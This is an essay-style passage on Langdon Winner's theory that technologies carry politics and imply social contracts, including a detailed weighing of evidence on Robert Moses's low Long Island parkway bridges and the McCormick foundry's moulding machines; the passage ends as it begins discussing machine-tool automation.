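# Langdon Winner's idea that building a technical system in a particular form implies a social contract

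## What Winner argued

Langdon Winner is an American political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute who works in science and technology studies, the field that examines how technical work and social life shape each other. His best-known claim is that the things people build, from bridges to power stations, can settle who holds power over whom, and that citizens should therefore examine a new technical system as carefully as they would a new law. He made the claim in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", an essay published in the journal *Daedalus* in 1980. The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), whose first three chapters contain most of the argument. An artefact is any made thing, such as a bridge, a harvester or a computer program. A technical system includes devices and the people, rules and organisations that keep them running.

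In the book Winner describes the adoption of a technical system as a kind of social contract. A social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, among the people who live under a set of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, the agreement of everyone subject to the rules shows that the rules are legitimate, just or binding. Thomas Hobbes, in 1651, imagined people without any government, in constant fear of one another, and argued that they would agree to give up their right to fight and hand power to a sovereign. John Locke gave his imaginary people rights and a moral law from the start, and had them consent to government to gain settled laws, judges and enforcement. The agreement can also be tacit, as it is in Winner's contracts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* gives a much older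 example from Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates refuses to escape from prison because he believes that by staying in Athens when he was free to leave, he agreed to obey its laws.

### Against the neutral tool

Winner says most people divide technology into making and using. Engineers make things, and everyone else picks them up, uses them and puts them down. On this view a tool has no moral character of its own. A person can use the same knife to slice bread or stab someone, and only that person deserves praise or blame.

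Winner thinks this leaves out most of what happens when people take up a new technology, because their activities change around it. He imagines two neighbours on the same street, one walking and one driving. The driver slows down, honks and shouts through the window to invite the walker to dinner. The walker is startled and cannot make out the words. Then a car behind starts honking and the driver has to move on. The invitation fails because driving and walking have become two ways of being in a street that do not fit together well. Neither man has misused anything, and knowledge of engines or traffic law would not explain the failure.

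Another of Winner's examples is smaller but illustrates the contract idea better. A student came to him on the day a term paper was due and said that the paper had crashed. Winner assumed that its argument had collapsed, but the student had written it on a shared computer that had gone down. The computer was already in use when Winner realised that he and the student were working out a new rule about which excuses a teacher should accept once students depend on machines that fail.

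He calls technologies that shape life this deeply "forms of life", a term he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used it for the shared activities that give words their meaning. Few families who bought early television sets meant to use them as babysitters, but that became one of television's most common uses. Winner grants that any one viewer can switch the set off, but a society that has arranged its evenings and conversation around television cannot simply do the same.

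Winner gives his definitions in the second chapter. "Politics" means "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do inside those arrangements. This broad definition covers factories, schools and welfare offices, whether or not anyone there votes. "Technology" means all of modern practical artifice, though he prefers the plural, "technologies", for particular pieces or systems of hardware. In practice he nearly always considers more than hardware. His discussion of railways includes their managers, and the better design he proposes extends to the social parts of a system.

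Winner criticises two views of technology. Naive technological determinism holds that technology develops by an inner logic and then moulds society to fit. Winner rejects it because it does not do justice to the real choices people make while a technology is taking shape. The opposite view, which he calls the social determination of technology, holds that the device hardly matters and that we should study the social and economic system around it instead. He has more sympathy with this view, and thinks that people who study the effects of "the computer" without asking who paid for it, and why, do not get very far. But taken literally, it implies that technical things do not matter at all, and that once researchers have found the powerful people behind a machine, they have nothing left to explain. Winner remarks that this comforts social scientists, who can go on using their existing models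 of interest groups, bureaucracies and classes.

Winner calls his own position the theory of technological politics, and it adds to the social explanation rather than replacing it. One asks who shaped a technology, then also examines the technology itself, including its height, its expense, how many people it takes to run, and who has access to the controls. In the preface to the second edition of *A Baleia e o Reator* (the book's Portuguese title), Winner (2020) recalled that social scientists had at first dismissed his question as a blunder, since political life offered so many more urgent subjects. By 2020, with researchers writing about the power of algorithms on internet platforms, he felt that the heresy had become a truism.

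### Two kinds of political artefact

Winner sorts political artefacts into two kinds, according to whether a different design would have made a political difference.

With a flexible technology, the choice of invention, design or arrangement settles an issue in a community, and it is easy to imagine a similar device, built or placed differently, that would have settled it another way. Winner's main examples are the low bridges over the Long Island parkways, the moulding machines in Cyrus McCormick's Chicago reaper works, and a mechanical tomato harvester from the University of California.

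Two of those examples involve an alleged plot, but Winner says his argument does not need one. In the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing fixtures kept them from moving about, and so from public life. Winner attributes this more to long neglect than to anyone's intention. He still considers it an arrangement of power, and thinks justice required a remedy once people had noticed it. In other cases, he argues, neither "intended" nor "unintended" fits, because the whole process of research and investment is biased in one direction and keeps producing breakthroughs for some groups that are setbacks for others. The psychologist Ernst Schraube goes further in *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics* (2021), arguing that the unintended politics of artefacts matter more than the intended kind because nobody has adequately imagined what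 they will mean for people's lives. On either account, a design can be unjust even if its designers meant well.

An inherently political technology appears to require, or to be strongly compatible with, a particular pattern of authority, whatever its designers do. Winner takes his boldest statement of this idea from "On Authority", an essay Friedrich Engels wrote against the anarchists in 1872. Engels imagined that the revolution had already happened and the workers owned the cotton mills. The cotton would still have to pass through a series of operations at a pace set by the steam engine, so the workers would still have to keep fixed hours and obey whoever coordinated the work. Engels thought the machinery of a big factory was far more despotic than the small capitalists had ever been. Karl Marx, in *Capital*, seems to have expected nearly the reverse, that mechanisation would eventually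 make the old factory hierarchy obsolete.

Winner draws two distinctions to sort out such disputes. First, a technology may require a social arrangement, in the practical sense that a car requires wheels, or it may only be strongly compatible with one. Many advocates of solar power made the weaker claim, that solar energy suits a democratic society but does not require one. Second, the arrangement may lie inside the system, like the discipline of the mill, or outside it, in the wider society. Proving that a system needs a certain arrangement inside it proves nothing about the society outside it. Winner uses Plato's example of a ship, which may well need one captain and an obedient crew at sea but only a caretaker at the dock.

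Winner's clearest example of an inherently political technology is the atomic bomb, which as long as it exists requires a rigid chain of command closed to outside influence, under any government. He thinks nuclear power is another example, but he is more cautious about railways and refineries. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued that nineteenth-century railways could not run safely and regularly without a hierarchy of salaried managers. Winner accepts that large systems are highly compatible with central control, but he leaves open whether they require it. He mentions car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia, which people cite as evidence that they do not. He adds that evidence alone cannot decide the question, because the answer also depends on which steps one accepts as practically necessary and how much weight one gives to other claims, such as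 a worker's right to share in running the factory.

By the end of the discussion, Winner softens his claim considerably, conceding that nothing human beings build is "required" in an absolute sense. In many instances, he says, calling a technology inherently political means that reasons of practical necessity have crowded out other reasons. When someone raises liberty or equality, the reply is that this is no way to run a railroad. Part of what looks like a property of the hardware is therefore a habit of argument among people who have come to depend on it. That habit may still be hard to change, but a claim that a technology is inherently political always needs checking, and the people who profit from the existing arrangement have a motive to make it. Winner also allows that a single system can be flexible in some respects and intractable in others.

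### Whether to build, and in what form

Winner distinguishes two decisions that a community makes about a technology. The first is whether to have it at all. He mentions food additives, dams, highways, an antiballistic missile and a supersonic airliner, and says that the reasons for and against are often as important as those for and against a major new law. The second decision comes after the community has said yes, and is about the technology's features. After a power company wins permission for a line, people can still fight over the route and the shape of the towers, and an organisation that has decided to install computers still has to decide which programs they will run and who will have access.

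Whether the decision to adopt a technology matters more than the choice of its features depends on the kind of technology. If it is flexible, its politics depend mostly on its features, but if it is inherently political, the decision to adopt it settles nearly everything, and later adjustments will not change the pattern of authority. For this reason, Winner thinks that disputes about a technology are often about which kind it is. Advocates of a system usually say that its faults are matters of design that engineers can fix, while opponents say that the faults are inherent in the system.

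Winner also argues that people have by far the most freedom the first time they introduce an instrument, system or technique. After that, choices become fixed in material equipment, economic investment and social habit, until the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes". Habit is the least visible of these. Winner's example is the car-bound cities of southern California, where people have stopped expecting anyone to walk, so walking can look suspicious. Police in San Diego repeatedly arrested a young man who liked long walks at night, though no law made walking a crime. His case went to the US Supreme Court, which found in his favour.

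Because early choices about a technology become hard to change, Winner compares new technologies to legislative acts and the founding of states, which set up a framework that lasts for generations. He exempts innovations that are more or less harmless, and would reserve close examination for those that substantially change what people do and take a substantial share of society's resources.

Winner's argument is awkward here because people are freest to choose at the beginning but, by his own account, usually understand the wider meaning of a choice only later. His reply, in effect, is that people could have seen much of this meaning earlier if they had looked, since a device's size, cost and need for supervision are evident in its design. That seems right for some systems and doubtful for others. People came to understand most of his detailed examples in hindsight, so those examples cannot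 show how often foresight would have worked.

### Contracts signed unread

In the book's first chapter, Winner writes that societies have judged new devices on narrow grounds: whether they meet a need, do the job better than the last device, make a profit or offer a convenience. The larger changes appear later, and people call them side effects. In technical matters, he argues, people therefore keep entering into social contracts whose terms are "revealed only after the signing". Signing here means building the system or starting to live with it, and the terms are the new roles, habits and relations of authority that come with it. The student's crashed term paper is a small example of such a contract.

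Winner attributed people's carelessness in signing these social contracts to what he called technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. He meant the idea to replace determinism, because a sleepwalker can wake up. Social scientists had tried to wake people through technology assessment, the systematic study of the consequences of new technologies, but in 1986 Winner was critical of it. He compared researchers who wait to measure "impacts" to people who pick themselves up after a bulldozer has rolled over them and carefully measure the treadmarks. Even researchers who made forecasts, he argued, usually treated the change itself as certain and left the public only to adapt.

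The literary scholar Richard Hughes Gibson treats the tacit contract as the thread that runs through Winner's book. In *Still Searching* (2020), he presents the internet as the obvious modern example. The scientists who made the early web imagined a place where anyone could build a site with a few simple tools. For much of the public, it has shrunk to a handful of platforms such as Facebook and Google, and people now live under terms they never read. Gibson adds that noticing one contract at a time does not help much.

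### The technical constitution

In the third chapter Winner moves from single contracts to the whole set of them. He begins with Plato, who held that politics is a *techne*, a practical craft like weaving or shipbuilding, and that its finest product is a good *politeia*, the constitution of a city. Jean-Jacques Rousseau later likened the lawgiver to an engineer who invents a machine, and the ruler to the mechanic who runs it. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed US Constitution in the *Federalist Papers*, wrote that the science of politics had improved like other sciences and now had reliable parts, including separate departments of government, legislative checks and independent judges.

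In all of these, the craft is a model for politics. Winner says nobody expected the reverse, that technical systems would themselves become a constitution, but he thinks they have. Factories, railways, power grids and broadcasting networks grew up over two centuries, invention by invention, with no general plan. Together they now settle questions that philosophers used to argue about: how large a community should be, who should command, and how much variety a free society needs. He calls this combined effect the technical constitution of society, and it works alongside the written one.

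Winner lists some of the contract's provisions. Modern transport and communications let a few centres control events over great distances. Organisations have grown to a size earlier generations would have called gigantic. Work runs by a chain of command, so people who count as free citizens outside the factory take orders all day inside it. This hierarchy took hold just as older ones based on religion and tradition were breaking down. Big systems drive out small ones, as agribusiness did to small farms, and a way of life disappears with them. Large organisations also gain power over the things that ought to check them, including markets, political bodies and people's own wants. Winner's example is advertising, whose methods had by then spread to election campaigns. He admits that technology is not the only cause of any of this.

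Winner compares the founders of the technical constitution unfavourably with the framers of the US Constitution. In his account, the framers had studied and debated the great questions of political thought, and they chose each feature of the government deliberately. They knew that its structure would shape the life of the nation for a long time, and they felt responsible for that. The founders of the technical constitution include Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and less famous men such as Samuel Insull, who built up electricity networks. They knew political struggle well. William Mulholland, for example, fought ruthlessly to bring the water of the Owens Valley to Los Angeles. But they thought mainly about profit, control of their organisations and the pleasure of invention, and seldom about what their systems would do to the structure of society or its justice.

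Hamilton asked in the first of the *Federalist Papers* whether people can set up good government by "reflection and choice" or must always depend on "accident and force". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the challenge that social contract theories of the state ultimately aim to meet. In Hamilton's terms, Winner's complaint is that Americans met this challenge for their written constitution but never took it up for the one formed by their technical systems.

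Thomas Jefferson warned in 1781 that manufacturing would make people dependent, and that dependent people would not sustain a republic. According to Winner, by the middle of the nineteenth century most Americans had come to believe instead that abundance and freedom were much the same thing. They thought that if machines produced enough for everyone, inequality would not matter, and neither would the form of the machines.

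### The questions for citizens

The public argument that remained about technology was narrow. Winner lists five grounds on which people in the 1980s would consider limiting a technology: danger to health or safety, exhaustion of a resource, damage to air, land or water, threats to species and wilderness, and exaggerated social strain. The distribution of power is not among them. He recalls colleagues who were studying electronic funds transfer, then a new way of moving money between banks by computer. They had concluded that it could shift power from small banks to large ones and put privacy at risk, and they asked him how to make policymakers care. He suggested that they show it caused cancer in laboratory animals. His colleagues had foreseen the terms of the contract early enough, which answers part of the doubt about foresight, but they had no audience that would accept those terms as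 a reason to limit the technology.

His remedy is a process of technological change under democratic discipline. When someone proposes a new technical system, citizens, in person or through people they elect, would first study "the social contract implied by building that system in a particular form". Winner has them ask:

- Do the conditions that the system would create match the citizens' best sense of who they are, and of what they want their society to be?
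- Who would gain power from the change, and who would lose it?
- Are those conditions compatible with equality, social justice and the common good?

Winner writes that a technology whose implied contract is incompatible with the society people have deliberately chosen "ought to be excluded from society altogether". He makes no exception for cheap or efficient systems. But he applies the rule only to a "generic variety" of technology, by which he means an inherently political technology of an unfriendly sort. Where only the particular form is at fault, the remedy is to build the technology in another form. His two kinds of artefact therefore correspond to his two kinds of decision, and anyone who calls for a ban on Winner's grounds has to show that no redesign would help.

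Winner's questions changed a little over the years. In *Design as an Arena of Choice*, a talk to engineers and social scientists, Winner (2002) asked what larger good a design was meant to achieve, who exactly stood to benefit, and who, if anyone, stood to lose. He was arguing against the fatalistic habit of saying that this is simply where the technology is headed. He thought attention to design brings back the possibility of choice, because a design could have been otherwise. The 2002 questions are about benefit and loss in general, while the 1986 questions are about power. A system may leave everyone a little richer and still move all the decisions into one office, and only asking about power is sure to reveal that shift.

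Winner gives the questions no order of importance, and does not say what to do when they conflict or how a divided people should find its "best sense" of itself. He leaves that to debate, and asks for new institutions in which technical experts and ordinary citizens would regularly meet face to face. He accepts that the debate would sometimes reach conclusions that an engineer or an economist would not recommend. He is wary even of allies who defend a more democratic design by arguing that it is also more efficient, because although they may win, they have agreed that some purposes can no longer be mentioned in public.

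Gibson calls the first edition a "noble failure" in this respect, since no grand institutions for examining new technologies arose in the decades after it. The nearest American equivalent, the Office of Technology Assessment, was older than the book. Congress had set it up in 1972 as a small unit to advise it on emerging technologies. Accepting a prize from his academic society in 2020, Winner (2021), in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, spoke of the office much more warmly than he had spoken of technology assessment in 1986, though he did not claim that it had ever been powerful. He remembered meetings in Washington where the researchers sat at an inner rectangle of tables and people from business sat in chairs around them. The business people were broadly content with assessment so long as Congress did not use it to limit their plans. Proposals to bring in ordinary citizens made little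 headway. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, ended the office's funding.

Several European countries kept similar offices, and Winner suggested that the United States revive its own. He also wanted a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts, with members perhaps chosen by lot, to research coming technologies and hold public debates on them. In a July 2021 postscript, he wrote that the prospect seemed more remote than ever.

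## The low bridges over the Long Island parkways

Winner's most famous example of a flexible technology is a set of road bridges on Long Island, east of New York City. Robert Moses, an official who built much of New York's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s, laid out landscaped roads called parkways across the island. Drivers could take them to Jones Beach, a large public park that Moses had also built. In his 1986 book Winner points out that many of the bridges over these parkways are oddly low. Some leave only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses are about twelve feet tall. According to Winner, Moses specified the height of some two hundred bridges to discourage buses, out of class bias and racial prejudice. The low bridges would leave the parkways to white people with cars and make it harder for poor people and Black people, who usually travelled by public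 transport, to get to the beach. Winner adds that Moses "made doubly sure" of this by vetoing a plan to extend the Long Island Railroad to Jones Beach.

Drivers used the parkways for ordinary travel, and nobody misused the bridges. For Winner, the political decision came earlier, when someone set the height of the bridges, and its effects would outlast Moses and his alliances. After a time, Winner writes, the inequality became "just another part of the landscape".

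The story combines three claims: that Moses meant the bridges to keep poor and Black people away, that the bridges did keep them away, and that, in general, the shape of a built thing can shut people out. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a plan can fail and a bridge can block buses even if nobody intended it to. Critics have argued mostly about Moses and Long Island, although Winner's theory depends only on the third claim.

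### What Moses intended

Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's Pulitzer Prize-winning 1974 biography of Moses. Caro's main witness was Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers and later general manager of the Long Island State Park Commission. In Caro's account, Moses vetoed the railway branch to keep poorer families out of his parks, and then told Shapiro to build the parkway bridges too low for buses. In a 2016 interview, excerpted in the web post *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever*, Caro recalled Shapiro explaining that Moses first had a law passed to keep buses off the parkways, but that a later legislature could change it. Caro quoted Shapiro as saying, "It's very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up."

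Shapiro was in a position to know, and as a close associate of Moses he had no obvious reason to invent something so damaging to him. But he was remembering an order from the 1920s almost half a century later. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges looked for support and reported in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that, as far as he could judge, there was no other or earlier source for the intention behind the bridges. Moses attacked the biography in a 23-page statement that called Caro's views on engineering and transport amateurish and infantile. Caro (1974) replied that the book had 83 pages of notes and drew on 522 interviews over seven years. That is reassuring about the book as a whole, but less so about the bridge story, for which the notes cite only Shapiro. Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York at Columbia University who had set several generations of students to check episodes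 in the biography, told Joerges that many of the episodes had turned out to be doubtful or tendentious.

Caro's second witness, Lee Koppelman, a regional planner on Long Island, gave evidence about the height of the bridges and inferred Moses's motive from it. He told Caro that he was driving along a parkway when a bridge struck him as low. He stopped at the next one, measured it against his arm, and saw that it was well short of fourteen feet. Then he bought a yardstick and measured another, which came to eleven feet at the kerb, where an arched bridge is lowest. He measured no more because he felt he already knew what Moses had done.

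The vetoed railway branch is better established, since Joerges accepts that Moses blocked it, though he doubts Caro's explanation. Moses had fallen in love with Long Island in the early 1920s, when he moved his young family to Babylon, and he believed that the railway and the ordinary roads were letting private developers and commerce ruin it. On this reading, he built parks and parkways to save what was left, and a railway to the beach would have brought in the development he was trying to keep out. Joerges adds that Moses also pushed to modernise the railways, which does not fit a simple hostility to public transport. Still, either a wish to protect the scenery or a wish to keep out the poor could explain the veto, and Moses may have had both motives.

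The bus permits are the most direct evidence of racial exclusion, because an official can refuse a permit based on who is asking, while a low bridge stops every tall vehicle. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reproduces Caro's account that buses needed a permit to enter a state park and that Black groups that chartered buses found permits very difficult to get, particularly for Jones Beach. Caro also writes that Moses considered Black people inherently dirty. Joerges does not discuss the permits. He says that Moses was a "structural racist", as was practically everyone in the East Coast establishment of the time, but never pursued an explicitly racist scheme. If Caro was right about the permits, there was such a scheme in Moses's parks.

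Joerges mainly argues that the low bridges have an ordinary explanation. Parks commissioners across the United States barred trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways, so engineers had no reason to make the bridges high enough for buses. Timothy Davis, a specialist in American scenic roads, told Joerges that the rule went back to the nineteenth century, when designers thought of a parkway as a long, thin park with a carriage drive through it. Heavy wagons damaged the surface and spoiled the retreat from the city, and the early motor buses were slow and unwieldy. Joerges knew of one exception, the memorial parkway from Washington to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon, which admitted buses only after a long fight. American engineers also wrote to him that Long Island already had good transport and that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for little benefit.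 Joerges adds that Moses had each bridge designed to suit its surroundings, which he takes as a sign that Moses was mainly thinking about landscape.

This makes the low bridges less suspicious, but it does not contradict Shapiro, who also said that a law kept buses off the parkways. In his version, Moses built the bridges low in case the law was one day repealed, and a nationwide rule could be repealed too. The ban explains why an honest engineer might have built a low bridge, but it leaves open whether Moses was pleased to make the ban permanent. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) acknowledged that his own version could also be contested and that he had deliberately chosen historians who took a kinder view of Moses. He had added technical detail only after a reviewer complained that the first draft had too little proof.

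If the design was ordinary, the bridges should have been about as high as those on other parkways, but Joerges gave no measurements from other parkways. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, made the comparison in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). He compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses planned the Southern State in 1925 to improve access to Jones Beach. Campanella agreed with Joerges that excluding commercial vehicles was normal and had nothing to do with race. He also found that Moses's designers had copied their bridges from slightly older parkways in Westchester County, north of the city. The bridges there were also low, but the Southern State bridges were substantially lower than the others. Clearance on the eastbound side averaged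 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four of the bridges were under eight feet.

The comparison reached a large audience in November 2021, after Pete Buttigieg, then the US transportation secretary, cited the low underpasses at a White House briefing as an example of racism in design. Republican politicians mocked him. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, reviewed the scholarship, and Brasuell (2021) summarised his findings in *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. Kessler pointed out that the biography's notes name only Shapiro. He cited Joerges against the story and Campanella in its favour, and advised Buttigieg to keep to what is "historically unimpeachable". Brasuell objected that one disputed anecdote does not change much, since other evidence firmly establishes that planners designed American roads with racist aims.

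The difference in height that Campanella measured may not have affected whether buses could pass. If the Westchester bridges were already too low for buses, building lower still did nothing more to keep them out, and the difference is weak evidence of a plan. Whether those bridges were too low depends on how tall buses were in the 1920s, and Winner's twelve feet is the height of a modern coach. Even if the difference did matter, it shows only that Moses built lower than others did, and he might have done so to save money.

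NYC Urbanism concludes from the bridge heights, the veto and Shapiro's account that Moses likely ordered the bridges lowered to keep out poorer and minority New Yorkers. That goes a little too far. Moses probably wanted buses off his parkways, and he may well have told Shapiro to make sure of it. The permits make it plausible that he chose the height to keep Black people from the beach, but that claim depends on one man's memory of a conversation.

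### What the bridges did

Even if Shapiro was right in every detail, the bridges might have made little difference to who went to Jones Beach. A law already kept buses off the parkways, so they would have stayed away even if the bridges had been taller. Either the law or the bridges would have been enough to keep buses out, so while both were in force, the exclusion can't be attributed to the bridges alone. Shapiro implied this when he described the bridges as insurance.

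In Joerges's view, people also didn't have to use a parkway to reach the sea. He lists a railway that had run since 1877 and a dense network of ordinary roads, some parallel to the parkways. Moses later built the Long Island Expressway alongside the parkways to relieve the traffic. Davis told Joerges that working-class families could buy cheap new or second-hand cars by the 1920s, and mentioned an argument that the spread of car ownership in that decade let far more people use parkways and drive for pleasure than in the age of the carriage.

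Joerges's argument is a good reply to people who say that the bridges sealed off the beach, but Winner wrote only that one consequence was to "limit access". Caro explained that buses had to take local roads, which made the trip discouragingly long. A family that can get to the beach in two hours instead of one still has access in Joerges's sense, but it may well stay at home. The railway did not run to Jones Beach either, because Moses had vetoed the branch.

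Evidence about who went to the beach is thin on both sides. In another extract from the 2016 interview, *It's very hard to tear down a bridge* (2020), Caro remembers spending many afternoons at Jones Beach while he was working night shifts, without noticing that there were no Black people there. He later counted the visitors by race. The count doesn't show what kept other people away, and by then the bridges, the bus ban, the permits and the missing railway had all been in place for decades. Joerges says that few poor Black people go to Jones Beach even now, when many more Black families own cars and no politician tries to exclude them. He infers that they had other reasons to go elsewhere, but admits that he did no survey and relied on correspondents' possibly impressionistic reports. Even if those reports are accurate, people may avoid a place long after they stop being excluded from it.

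Money was probably another reason poor families stayed away from the beaches. Joerges quotes a 1951 report in which Moses told the mayor of New York that an 80-cent one-way fare was a major deterrent to using the beaches and drove low-income families to Coney Island, which was badly overcrowded. The report reads as though Moses wanted these families to come, but he would not have told the mayor otherwise. His friend Frances Perkins, who became US secretary of labor, remembered how harshly he spoke of ordinary visitors, whom he thought dirty and accused of littering the beach with bottles. She thought he cared about the public in general but disliked the actual people in it. Whatever Moses felt, the fare would have kept poor families away even if the bridges had been higher.

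Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist of science, had made a broader version of this complaint in a 1991 article that Joerges quotes. Woolgar argued that stories like Winner's depend on a definite account of what the technology did. Winner treats it as settled that the bridges kept people out, although it is very hard to separate a technology's effect from everything else going on around it, and other people might describe the outcome quite differently. Woolgar thought that such stories appealed to people partly because they link a motive neatly to a result.

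In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, a reply to Joerges, Woolgar and Geoff Cooper (1999) treated the bridge story as an urban legend, a tale that people keep retelling and changing and that nobody can ever finally confirm or refute. They thought Joerges had not cleared Moses, because nobody had established Moses's true intentions. Joerges answered that urban legends have no known author and no traceable documents, whereas everyone knows where Winner and Caro published their versions of the story. He preferred to call it a parable, and said his real complaint was that students were being taught parables as if they were findings.

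Woolgar was right to ask for evidence of the bridges' effect, which Winner had not provided. The idea that nobody could ever provide it is much less convincing, because a researcher could learn a good deal from attendance records, old bus timetables and permit applications about who tried to reach Jones Beach and what stopped them. Nobody has shown how much effect, if any, the bridges had while the bus ban was in force.

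### What a low bridge can do

On the evening of 8 April 2018, a charter bus carrying teenagers home from a spring-break trip hit an overpass on the Southern State Parkway in Lakeview. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New York high school students injured when bus strikes overpass* (2018), the crash seriously injured six passengers, left 37 others with minor injuries, and wrecked the bus's roof from end to end. The Long Island newspaper Newsday reported that the bus was about twelve feet tall and that signs gave the clearance as between 7 feet 7 inches and 10 feet. New York still bars charter and school buses from its parkways, and drivers of tall vehicles have hit the low overpasses there hundreds of times, according to Newsday.

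The crash bears on Joerges's claim, at the end of his article, that the power of a built thing comes from the right to control a space that it represents, not from its form. The people who grant, contest and change such rights decide who gets in. He writes that limits can be shown to come from the shape of a structure only rarely, and in the most trivial senses. For most drivers on most days he is right, because they obey the sign and never test the clearance. But the driver in 2018 ignored or missed the rule, and the bridge stopped him anyway. If New York decided to run express buses to Jones Beach along the Southern State, it could change the regulation quickly but would then have to rebuild the bridges. Shapiro described this difference between rules and bridges to Caro, and it holds whether or not Moses ever said it.

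A low bridge excludes tall vehicles, but Winner's claim is about people. The claim also requires that the people who travel by bus have no good alternative and are mostly poor or Black. The bridge's politics therefore depend on its form and also on wages, car ownership and where people live, which change while the bridge stays as it is. Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, made much the same point about automatic door closers, which he said discriminate against the very young, the very old and anyone carrying parcels. He thought that the power of a thing depended on what else people had connected it to. Joerges compares the door closers with Moses's bridges, which discriminate against luxury coaches too.

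A low bridge does not have to come from a plan to keep buses out. In November 2004 a coach taking high-school students to Mount Vernon hit an overpass on the George Washington Memorial Parkway, as the US National Transportation Safety Board recorded in *Motorcoach Collision With the Alexandria Avenue Bridge Overpass*. Joerges gave this parkway as the exception that let buses in, and its designers had nothing to gain from a bridge that a tour bus could hit. One accident cannot show how all parkway bridges came to be low, but it does show that an obstacle to buses can exist on a road meant to carry them. This does not undermine Winner's general claim, because he had said all along that designs could shut people out through neglect. Buildings without ramps are a far better documented case of this than anything on Long Island.

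Winner has not defended the history in detail. When Joerges interviewed him in 1994, he said he was interested in moral issues, not theories: "My point is not explanatory, it is about political choices." Joerges was unpersuaded, because Winner's essay does offer an explanation, and readers take it as one. Winner told the story again in the preface to the 2020 edition of the book. He now put the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road, and called Koppelman an associate of Moses who had recalled Moses's purpose. In Caro's book, Shapiro was the associate and Koppelman was the man with the yardstick. Winner thought the bridges fascinated people because the barrier was covert. He added that whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can prompt a search for other cases.

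Joerges had already collected mistakes of this kind from other authors. One German journal article described Moses as an architect and the parkways as Autobahnen that were the only way to the beaches, and said that Winner had discovered the low bridges himself after growing suspicious. Joerges expected people to cite the story less as theories of deliberate social control went out of fashion, but this has not happened. A machine-learning paper, *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), opens with the bridges and cites Winner for evidence that someone built them low to keep buses out. In March 2024, after a container ship brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, people on social media shared Buttigieg's 2021 remark as if it were about that collapse, and PolitiFact (2024) explained that it was not.

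Even if the story is true, its popularity causes another problem. History News Network's *Robert Moses is Dead* argues that planners who treat Moses as a bogeyman miss how ordinary he was. He had unusual power over one city, but builders, state transport departments and elected bodies elsewhere shared his approach, and the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 funded it across the country. Joerges suspected that social scientists, too, could blame Moses for the car-centred city and so feel less responsible for it themselves. Most of the damage that American road building did to Black neighbourhoods came from routes that officials approved in public, not from secret instructions to engineers.

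## Machines in the foundry, the machine shop and the tomato field

Winner's other examples of flexible technology come from workplaces. The evidence for these is better than for the bridges, because employers and workers often fought openly over wages and control, and economists later measured some of the results. The examples are a moulding machine used in a Chicago foundry in the 1880s, a method of automating machine tools that American engineers developed after the Second World War, and a tomato harvester that took over harvesting of the Californian crop in the 1960s. Only the moulding machine case involved anything like a plot.

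### The moulding machines

Cyrus McCormick's company built reapers, the horse-drawn machines that cut grain, at a large plant in Chicago. Many of the parts were iron castings, and the foundry depended on skilled moulders to make them. A moulder packed damp sand around a pattern of the part, lifted the pattern out, and poured molten iron into the hollow. In the mid-1880s the company brought in pneumatic moulding machines, which ran on compressed air. Winner puts their cost at about $500,000 and says they were largely untested.

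Winner takes the story from Robert Ozanne's history of labour relations at the company. Cyrus McCormick II, the founder's son, was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders at the time. He saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised the union's Chicago branch. Unskilled labourers ran the new machines and made worse castings at a higher cost than before, so the purchase is hard to explain as an attempt to save money. The company stopped using the machines after three years, but by then it had destroyed the union.

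The fight between McCormick and its workers was bitter. In May 1886 police fired on strikers outside the company's plant, and the next day someone threw a bomb at a protest meeting in Haymarket Square.

The phrase about the bad element is better evidence of motive than anyone has for Moses, because it seems to be the employer's own and does not depend on an engineer's memory of the 1920s. But it is about the men and does not mention the machines. Winner relies on Ozanne for the link between the two. The machines' poor results do not prove the motive either, since a company that buys an untested machine to save money may also get poor results.

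McCormick also had ordinary reasons to try mechanical moulding. According to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *International Molding Machine Company* (1940), a catalogue entry for a photograph, Henry Pridmore began designing and building early moulding machines for McCormick in 1884. The firm he started was still supplying McCormick's successor, International Harvester, in 1940. It is unclear whether Pridmore built the machines that McCormick abandoned, but mechanical moulding evidently remained in use. Most likely, McCormick wanted both cheaper castings and a foundry without the union, and got only the second.

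Winner himself mentions the machines alongside the police repression of the Chicago labour movement, and a union under that much pressure might have collapsed without them. The case also fits awkwardly with his idea that early choices become fixed in equipment, because McCormick scrapped the machines after three years, whereas the bridges are still standing. Scrapping the machines would not by itself have brought the union back, however.

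### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s a skilled machinist read the drawing, set the speed and depth of the cut, and guided the tool by hand. Manufacturers wanted to automate this work, but many shops made small batches of different parts, so they needed a machine that could switch from one part to another with a change of program. The reference publisher EBSCO lists several approaches that engineers considered, including record-playback and numerical control.

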